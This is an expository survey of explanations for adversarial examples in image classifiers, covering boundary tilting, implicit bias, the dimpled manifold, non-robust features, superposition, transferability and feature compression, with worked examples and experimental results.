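In a simple example, each data point has two coordinates. The first is exactly 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a vertical line through the origin separates them, and each centre has a margin of 1.

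Now turn the line by 85° about the origin. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, becomes (cos 85°, sin 85°), or about (0.087, 0.996), so a point $(1, t)$ gets the score

$$0.087 + 0.996\,t.$$

The margin at the centre has shrunk from 1 to 0.087. A point of this class falls on the wrong side only if $t$ is below about −0.087. That is more than four standard deviations from zero, so it happens roughly six times in a million. A test on ordinary data would almost never reveal the tilt, but an attacker can cross the boundary by moving a point 0.087 nearly straight down.

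Tanay and Griffin worked out how many labels a tilt changes. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, with variance $v_1$ in the original direction of the weight vector and $v_2$ in the direction towards which it turns. Turning it from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes this share of the labels:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

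If $v_2$ is a millionth of $v_1$, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. The same tilt makes the margin more than six times smaller for a point at zero in the second direction. If the data don't vary in the second direction at all, no tilt of less than 90° changes any label.

They measure vulnerability by the deviation angle, the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line through the two class averages. In the example, it is 0° for the vertical boundary and 85° for the tilted one. The deviation angle measures only direction, so a classifier with an angle of 0° can still have tiny margins if the class averages are close together.

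### Overfitting as the reason for the tilt

This shows that a boundary can tilt, but not that training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting causes the tilt, and they tested this on linear classifiers. They reused their images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half, which a linear classifier had learned without acquiring adversarial examples. This time they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. No classifier can do better than chance on those, so the lowest achievable error rate is 2.5%.

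They trained a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates the classes with the widest gap. With regularisation, which tolerates some training errors to keep the weights smaller, it mislabelled 2.2% of the training images and had a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, including the pure noise, and the angle was 87°. The second classifier was easy to fool with faint, noise-like perturbations, much like those that fool deep networks.

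Real digits gave a similar result. Tanay and Griffin separated threes from sevens at seven levels of regularisation, and the deviation angle rose from 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularisation than that, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weight vector moved towards directions in which digits vary little. It never moved into directions in which they don't vary at all, because tilting that way wouldn't help to separate any training images.

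The researchers changed the regularisation themselves, so the experiments show that it controls the tilt of these linear classifiers. However, the usual penalty on large weights limited the tilt only when the classifier received raw pixel values. Many pipelines first rescale their inputs so that each has the same spread. In the two-coordinate example, this divides the second coordinate by 0.02, so a modest weight of 1 on the rescaled coordinate is equivalent to a weight of 50 on the original. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel, the deviation angle rose to about 86° even with the best regularisation setting. The tilt did not show up in the test error, which was only 1.2%, slightly lower than without rescaling.

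Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that a nonlinear version of the same process causes adversarial examples in deep networks. If so, the overfitting must be of a kind that doesn't show up on ordinary test data. The sphere network of Gilmer and colleagues, for example, had adversarial examples despite a perfect test score. Tanay and Griffin also acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

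### Examples that stop moving the boundary

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, argue that the loss function leaves some training examples close to the boundary. Each example pushes the boundary away from itself, but the push weakens once the network classifies it correctly. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, so an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 contributes a gradient of size 0.9, while one at 0.99 contributes 0.01. Rozsa and colleagues call this evolutionary stalling. An example that has just become correctly classified stays close to the boundary because misclassified examples dominate the weight updates.

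Their remedy, batch adjusted network gradients (BANG), enlarges the small gradients. At each layer, it compares the length $g_i$ of an example's gradient with the largest in the batch, $g_{\max}$, and multiplies it by

$$\left(\frac{g_{\max}}{g_i}\right)^{\gamma\,(1 - g_i/g_{\max})}.$$

With a typical setting of γ = 0.8, a gradient one hundredth as long as the largest grows about 38-fold, so correctly classified examples continue to influence the weight updates.

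On MNIST, BANG networks resisted FGSM mostly because of gradient masking. FGSM with no limit on its step size fooled an ordinary network on about 90% of digits but BANG networks on only 2% to 4%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Rozsa and colleagues report that nearly all of the failed attacks failed because the gradient was all zeros. An attack that doesn't use the gradient of the loss still succeeded on 94% to 99% of digits.

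BANG training does seem to have a smaller, real effect. The second attack needed larger perturbations against BANG networks. On CIFAR-10, their average L∞ size rose from about 20 brightness levels to between 48 and 77, though all of these are far above the usual limit of 8. Heavy random noise, a test that doesn't depend on gradients, also changed fewer of the networks' labels. The share fell from about 20% to 3% on MNIST and from 46.0% to 39.1% on CIFAR-10.

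Rozsa and colleagues tried making examples move the boundary again in already trained networks, which should help if the only problem is that examples stop moving it too early. The resulting robustness didn't come close to that of networks trained with BANG from the start. Stalling may still matter early in training, but it doesn't look like a few more effective updates can repair it.

### What happens if training never stops?

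Correctly classified examples keep pushing weakly on the boundary, because the loss never reaches zero. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, even very long training does not move the boundary to a safe distance.

Their result concerns implicit bias. Many different weight settings may fit the training data perfectly, and implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to end at particular ones. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs,

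$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where the sign of the output gives the class and the labels $y_i$ are +1 and −1. They rely on earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, which assume that training minimises the logistic or the exponential loss, that its steps are infinitely small, and that the network at some point classifies every training example correctly. The weights θ then grow without limit, but their direction approaches a point that meets the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

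$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Gradient descent roughly finds the smallest weights that still give every training example an output of at least 1, though it may not reach the true minimum. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. In a ReLU network, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the training examples.

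An example from Vardi and colleagues shows how. Let there be $d$ = 10,000 input values and as many training examples, each with a single nonzero value of $\sqrt{d}$ = 100 in a position of its own. Half of the examples are positive. Give the network one hidden unit per example and consider two ways to set the weights:

- With $w_j = 2x_j/d$ and a bias of −1, each unit outputs 1 on its own example. On every other example its input is −1, so it stays silent. An attacker needs a perturbation at least 50 long, because anything shorter can neither silence the right unit nor activate a wrong one.
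- With $w_j = x_j/d$ and no bias, each unit again outputs 1 on its own example. On every other example its input is exactly 0, so the slightest push activates it. An attacker can add a little of all 5,000 negative examples to a positive one. Each of their units then contributes −0.0004, which adds up to −2 and turns the output from +1 to −1. This perturbation is only 2.83 long.

Both networks fit the training data, but the second has smaller weights, so the bias towards small weights favours it.

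A robust network exists if every training example has length $\sqrt{d}$, the inner product of any two has absolute value at most $cd$ for some constant $c$ below 1, and there are at least as many hidden units as examples. No perturbation shorter than $(1-c)\sqrt{d}/4$ changes the label this network gives to a training example.

The theorem about training also takes examples of length $\sqrt{d}$. It further requires that each class make up at least a fixed share $q$ of the $m$ examples and that

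$$m \leq \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

where $p$ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. Then, for every network that meets the optimality conditions, a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ changes the label of every training example when the attacker subtracts it from the positive ones or adds it to the negative ones. Its length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(q^2m)}$. The number of hidden units and the starting weights make no difference. Because the perturbation depends only on the training data, it also fools every other network of this kind trained on the same data, which fits the observation that adversarial examples transfer.

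If the classes are equally large, $\sum_i y_i x_i$ points along the line between the class averages. Tanay and Griffin count that direction as zero tilt, so this mechanism isn't boundary tilting. The perturbation is short because the class averages are close together. In the example with 10,000 values, the averages are 2 apart, whereas any two individual examples are 141 apart.

Vardi and colleagues tested the theory on random points with up to 1,000 dimensions, training until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. A single short perturbation still changed the labels of at least 92% of the training examples. This held with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows, and the perturbation's length hardly depended on whether the network had 100 hidden units or 8,000. Stalling can't be the whole explanation in these networks, because training continued almost to the limit.

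Photographs don't meet the conditions of the theorem. They resemble one another, so their inner products are large, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 input values per image. An extension partly relaxes the conditions by applying them only to examples whose output is exactly 1 and letting the rest of the dataset be any size. Both versions cover only networks with one hidden layer and prove vulnerability only on training examples. The experiments also used random labels, so the networks had no rule to learn.

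*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) addresses that last limitation by proving a similar result for data in well-separated clusters. The proof again assumes a two-layer ReLU network, infinitely small steps and the logistic or exponential loss. The trained network classifies new data well but isn't robust, even though a robust network could classify the data correctly. The same bias can therefore lead to both good generalisation and small margins.

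### The dimpled manifold

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Many researchers assume that these images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) bases its account of training on this assumption.

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes the decision boundary as a thin sheet lying almost flat against the whole image manifold, rather than the usual picture of a wall between two groups of images. In this model, training first pulls the sheet close to the manifold, which the paper calls the clinging phase. It then pushes shallow dimples into the sheet, so that it passes just below the cats, say, and just above the images of the other class. An attacker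 only has to move a cat a short way down through the sheet to reach an image that the network labels differently but that still looks like a cat.

The dimples can be shallow because the network's score may change steeply perpendicular to the manifold. If the score changes by $G$ per unit of height and training requires a score of at least 1 at each image, a dimple of depth $1/G$ is enough. A large $G$ lets the network label neighbouring images differently without bending the sheet much, but it also limits the margin to about $1/G$.

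Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly when they trained small networks on points along a line in two dimensions and on a flat sheet in three. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50, which fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This agrees with the model. However, a boundary could also approach the images by tilting, and the distance was already small before training began.

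Measurements by Paiton and colleagues in 2026 give the model mixed support. In ordinary networks, the boundary tended to bow away from the image, as the bottom of a dimple would. But they also found 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close to the image, and a nearly flat sheet could not be close in all of them.

Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which would make the boundary turn more sharply. But Paiton and colleagues found that it flattened the boundary, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. Deeper dimples could fit that result only if they also became much wider. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

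### Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold both predict that adversarial perturbations point away from the data, in directions where ordinary images hardly vary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell developed the same idea in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), where each class has its own low-dimensional manifold. The implicit bias theorem does not predict this, because its perturbation is a weighted sum of training examples.

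To test the prediction, Shamir and colleagues first estimated where the manifold is using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it from the code. Small changes to the code give the directions along the manifold. They then ran PGD twice, restricting every step to those directions in one attack and to the perpendicular directions in the other. The perpendicular attack needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than an unrestricted attack, while the attack along the manifold needed much longer ones.

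That is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a manifold with so few dimensions. The table compares the measured lengths with those that Fawzi and colleagues' $\sqrt{n/k}$ rule predicts for a random subspace with $k$ of the $n$ dimensions. Both are given as multiples of the unrestricted attack's length.

| Dataset | Input values | Manifold dimensions | Attack along the manifold | Attack in a random subspace |
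|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacking along the manifold was harder than attacking along a random subspace of the same size on CIFAR-10, but easier on MNIST and ImageNet. The angles of ordinary PGD perturbations follow the same pattern. On MNIST and ImageNet, these perturbations were less perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors would be. For MNIST, Shamir and colleagues suggest this may be because even a linear classifier can handle the digits. The perturbations do lie mostly off the estimated manifold, but so does random noise, and there is little sign that networks are especially sensitive in those directions.

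The estimate of the manifold is also coarse relative to the size of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the unrestricted attack had an average L2 length of about 0.30, while the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88. The mean squared error that Shamir and colleagues also report would imply a distance of about 0.55. By either figure, real images are on average further from the estimated manifold than from their adversarial examples. Some of what counts as off the manifold may be fine detail in real photographs that the autoencoder discards.

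Shamir and colleagues also point out that perturbations along the manifold look meaningful. One such perturbation turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings, whereas the perpendicular perturbations looked like noise. But the autoencoder had been trained to produce images of objects such as planes and cars, so any change made through its code would tend to look like a change to an object.

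Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found some in the sphere task, where the manifold's shape is known exactly, using an attack that never left the spheres. But each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so the result may not carry over to images, whose manifold probably has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

The results of the image experiments differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, attacks along the estimated manifold had an average length of 1.87, nearly four times the common L2 budget of 0.5, so few of them would count as adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the average was 0.849 spread over 150,528 values, a typical change of about half a brightness level per value. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that such small changes are invisible, yet they altered the label while staying on the estimated manifold.

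## Does the weakness come from the features a network learns?

Tanay and Griffin treat a boundary close to the data as a flaw that brings almost no benefit on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the boundary lies there because networks rely on faint patterns that really do predict the class. A small change can reverse a faint pattern, so relying on these patterns makes a network both accurate and vulnerable.

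### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho.$$

It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

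$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can alter the input to make the feature point away from the correct label.

Suppose every image in one class is 60 brightness levels above mid-grey and every image in the other is 60 below. Each image in the first class also contains a fixed pattern of ±2 levels per pixel, which is reversed in the second class. If the brightness difference is divided by 60 and the pattern's strength by 2, both features equal the label, 1 or −1, on every image, so ordinary training gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can lower the brightness feature only from 1 to 0.87, while the same limit allows the pattern feature to be pushed from 1 to −3.

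Sometimes the faint feature is the better predictor. For example, one measurement might average ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first has a margin of 1 at the class centre but an error rate of 16%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. It is wrong about twice in ten million cases, but its margin is only 0.10.

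Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind, with two normally distributed classes. They trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier in effect counts standard deviations, whereas the attacker's budget counts plain L2 length. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, they show that adversarial training replaces the variance $s$ of each independent measurement with

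$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, the two weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.94. The margin rises to 0.74, at the price of a 13% error rate. This price isn't inevitable, because they also describe data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a non-robust one.

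### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations matched the labels:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and made a small perturbation that caused the classifier to output it. For CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5.
3. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".
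4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

One version used random targets. In the other, the true class determined the target, so all dogs, for example, became "cats". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
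| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target set by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Its training set labels every image that looks like a dog as "cat", so a network that learned only visible shapes would call an ordinary dog a cat. To answer "dog", the network must have learned the faint pattern from other images that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". It classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

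With random targets, some of the accuracy could come from perturbations that add a little visible evidence for the target. Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage is a poor explanation for the accuracy with fixed targets, where the visible evidence mostly points to the wrong class.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on the experiment, prompted a debate about whether the new network merely copies the old one (distillation). Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network must be copying features, as they claim, rather than weights.

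### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker doesn't need these patterns. He trained ten further networks and looked for perturbations that made the attacked network output the target class while the other ten kept the correct one. At each step, the attack lowered the sum

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)],$$

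where $f$ is the attacked network and the $f_i$ are the others. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the label of the next class in the list. The table shows how often each attack produced its target class in the attacked network and in a freshly trained one. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave ordinary test images their true label or the next one.

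| Attack | Attacked network | Fresh network | True label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations almost always fooled the attacked network but hardly ever fooled another, and a network trained on them learned only the visible shapes. So nearly every image he attacked had a neighbour that was adversarial for reasons peculiar to one network. His PGD results also qualify the original finding, because the trained network followed the faint patterns more often than the visible shapes with L2 perturbations, but less often with L∞ perturbations.

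Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and changes of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one epoch, but fitting the wrong labels made it vulnerable, much as training without regularisation tilted the boundary in Tanay and Griffin's work.

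He also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is so broad that any robust feature can be altered to meet it, so the existence of non-robust features reveals little about a dataset. Suppose two corner pixels are black in every image. Adding 100 times the difference between them to the brightness feature produces a feature that agrees with brightness on all the data, but an attacker can reverse it by slightly brightening one corner. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such combinations, but point out that networks trained on the relabelled images could not have generalised from them.

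They also never claimed that useful patterns are the only cause. They concluded that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they use such patterns, even if someone removes every other defect. Nakkiran's examples don't contradict that conclusion, but they mean that removing the patterns might not be enough.

### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help with any task besides the one that revealed them. They used an ordinary classifier to make images containing these features, then trained networks on those images using several methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. Diffusion models learn to remove noise, and masked image modelling fills in hidden patches. To score each method, they trained a linear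 classifier on the resulting codes and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with ordinary supervised training, but only 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Images made from an adversarially trained classifier's features scored between 0.775 and 0.880 across the three methods. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

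The design favours that conclusion because a supervised classifier selected the patterns. A pattern only needs to predict the label to cause a classifier's mistakes; it doesn't need to help reconstruct a picture. The results do show that the data alone don't determine which patterns a network will use.

### Separating the two kinds of adversarial example

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether the adversarial examples that ordinary attacks find use predictive patterns. They retrained the attacked network four times from different starting weights and averaged the four outputs. They then measured how far a perturbation moved this average, relative to the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the retrained networks respond as if the image had changed class, while a score near 0 means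 only the attacked network responds, which they call an adversarial bug.

The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
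| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against an ordinary network, the weakest attacks mostly find bugs, while attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 almost never do. This doesn't show that bugs are rare at that budget, because PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, and the figures describe only the final images. Nakkiran found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255.

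The bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct label, while ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95% of the time.

Sharpness-aware training made bugs less common but left the useful patterns as fragile as ordinary training did. In both cases, an attacker needed an average L∞ change of about 0.013, or roughly three brightness levels, to alter them. Adversarial training raised this to 0.051, or 13 levels. The sharpness-aware result is some of the best evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct, because the training reduced one and not the other. That reading depends on the assumption that transfer between retrained networks indicates a pattern in the data, and Crawford and colleagues themselves expect a continuum between the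 two kinds.

### Can cleaned data make a network robust?

If useful but fragile patterns cause the weakness, removing them from the training images should help. Ilyas and colleagues tried this too. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and changed it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. The new image should contain the features the robust network uses and little else that predicts the label. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way had substantial robust accuracy, which Ilyas and colleagues took as evidence that the weakness comes partly from the dataset.

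Training on cleaned data does improve robustness, but mainly against small perturbations. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, it raised accuracy under PGD at 3/255 from 3.7% to 42.2%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues also found limited robustness under AutoAttack, and hardly any when they trained on the cleaned images with other methods. They suggested that robust features might not be enough to make a network robust.

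Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that non-robust features came back. At 8/255, over 90% of the successful attacks on the network trained with cleaned data scored above 0.10, so they weren't bugs. A robust feature may be a combination of many fragile ones, and ordinary training on the cleaned images can learn the fragile features without combining them. So the cleaning never fully removed the suspected cause, and its failure at 8/255 isn't evidence against that cause.

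### Features that share dimensions

Superposition, the cause that Gorton and Lewis suspect, concerns how a network stores its features rather than which features the data contain. A layer with two units can give two features perpendicular directions, so that neither affects the other. A third feature has to overlap with them. The most even arrangement puts three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120°:

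$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big), \quad v_3 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big).$$

If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer holds the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Later layers can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto its direction:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

Here $v_j \cdot v_i = \cos 120° = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. Pushing one feature by ε raises its own readout by ε and lowers the other two readouts by ε/2 each. An attacker can therefore lower feature 1's readout by ε without pushing feature 1 itself, by pushing the other two features by ε each. With hundreds of overlapping features, many small pushes add up. On ordinary inputs, only a few features are active at once, which keeps the interference small.

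Overlap doesn't always change a classification. If the three features are classes and the largest readout wins, each readout is $1.5\,a_j$ minus half the total, so the strongest class still wins. For the classification to change, the interference has to be uneven. Suppose four classes are arranged at right angles in two dimensions, with class 1 opposite class 3 and class 2 opposite class 4. The readouts of classes 1 and 2 are then $a_1 - a_3$ and $a_2 - a_4$. An input with strengths 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0 belongs to class 1. Raising the third strength to 0.2 changes the readouts of classes 1 and 2 to 0.3 and 0.4, so the network outputs class 2 even though class 1 still has the greatest strength.

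In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on a task of this type. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, and a linear network has to pass the information through $m$ hidden units. The researchers could recompute the correct class after any perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

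With as many hidden units as classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to all the others, and 1,000 attacks at each tested strength produced no adversarial examples. With the number of hidden units $m$ fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. When one class was kept perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. In this setting, superposition is enough to make the network vulnerable, and removing it eliminates the vulnerability.

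They also derived the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$,

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps inputs to hidden units and $w_j$ holds the output weights of class $j$. PGD's perturbations matched this direction with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. That confirms the calculation more than the cause, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition.

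Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. They used the overlaps between the class weights to predict how an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car would affect the scores of the other eight classes. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. The high correlation with two units is not surprising, because a narrow layer leaves an attack few directions to move in. That network was also only 58.7% accurate on ordinary images. Without an inserted layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) compressed the representation from about 29 effective dimensions to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

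Interference in the output layer therefore seems to explain little about attacks on a lightly regularised CIFAR-10 network. It may matter more on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Interference may also matter more in earlier layers, which these measurements didn't cover. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

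### Why adversarial examples transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained separately on similar images learn similar useful patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern in one network also affects the others. To test this, they trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks learn nothing useful from them.

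When networks store features in superposition, whether an attack transfers also depends on how they arrange those features. The best attack depends only on the overlaps between feature directions, so it is the same for two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often classes occurred together in the training data and compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition. When classes were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when classes occurred in pairs. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

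All the networks in this experiment used the same features, yet almost no adversarial examples transferred between them when the classes were independent. So, at least in toy models, shared features are not enough for transfer, and networks must also store them in a similar way. The two explanations are compatible, because the data influence both which features networks learn and how they arrange them. Vardi and colleagues' theorem gives another reason adversarial examples can transfer, at least for networks with one hidden layer.

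### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they ignore some of the evidence. They compare a network with a classifier they call optimal, which gives each input the label of the nearest known example.

In their simplest theorem, there are $d$ training points, each with $d$ random normal coordinates and its own class. The network is linear and outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Any two points are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a perturbation must be about half that length to fool the optimal classifier, which picks the class of the nearest training example. A perturbation of constant length is enough to fool the network, however large $d$ is. The network is therefore less robust than the optimal classifier by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$.

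The reason is that the score for one class has to be zero at all $d - 1$ other training points, so in $d$ dimensions it can depend on only one direction. A training point has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, but its component in that direction is typically about 1. With 3,072 coordinates, the points are about 78 apart and the optimal classifier tolerates a perturbation of length 39, but a perturbation of length about 2 can completely swap two of the network's outputs.

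Gao and colleagues prove the same scaling for two classes with $2^d$ points in total, far more than Vardi and colleagues' theorem allows. For nonlinear networks they prove a local version, which gives this scaling if the gradients point in random directions. Their general argument uses a straight line from an image to the nearest example of another class. Let θ be the angle between that line and the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Moving along the line changes the difference at cos θ times the rate of moving along the gradient. If the gradient has a similar length everywhere and cos θ is 0.15, an attacker who follows the gradient needs to move about 15% as far as one who follows the line.

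The cosine predicted the relative length of the attack well on small synthetic problems. With 17 input values and a nonlinear network, both were about 0.15. The MNIST test turned five sevens into ones by erasing part of a stroke, and took half the distance between the two pictures as the change needed to alter a person's answer. The attacks needed between 25% and 82% of that change, but the cosines at the original images were only 0.22 to 0.33. An estimate that tracked the gradient along the whole line between the two pictures came close to the actual attack length for four of the five digits.

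The ImageNet test used four photographs of English springers, each paired with the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. Attacks needed perturbations about 5.8 long, roughly 6% to 7% of half the distance between the two photographs, and the theory predicted 3% to 8%. But the cosines along the lines were almost all below 0.01, close to what random directions would give with so many pixels. Two photographs of dogs also differ in pose and background, so the distance between them is a poor guide to how much change a good classifier could tolerate. The nearest-example rule is optimal for the synthetic data but would not recognise dogs well.

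Gao and colleagues also reinterpret non-robust features. In their model, the fragile direction is one part of a robust feature, and a robust classifier would need it along with the parts the network ignores. Removing it from the data would therefore be a mistake. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' explanation of why cleaned data didn't produce robust networks.

### Which accounts explain where the boundary lies?

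Non-robust features can explain small margins without assuming them. If a faint pattern predicts the class well, minimising the ordinary loss gives it a large weight, which moves the boundary close to the data. Boundary tilting has the same geometry, but the direction of the tilt need not help classify new images. The relabelling experiment shows that at least some of these directions do help.

Superposition can also explain the boundary's position, since the overlaps between features determine which inputs give two classes equal scores. Feature compression explains the position only where the theorems apply. Elsewhere, cos θ describes the boundary's orientation but doesn't explain why training produced it. With Nakkiran's black and white images, fitting wrong labels is enough to give a network adversarial examples, even without fragile patterns or superposed classes.

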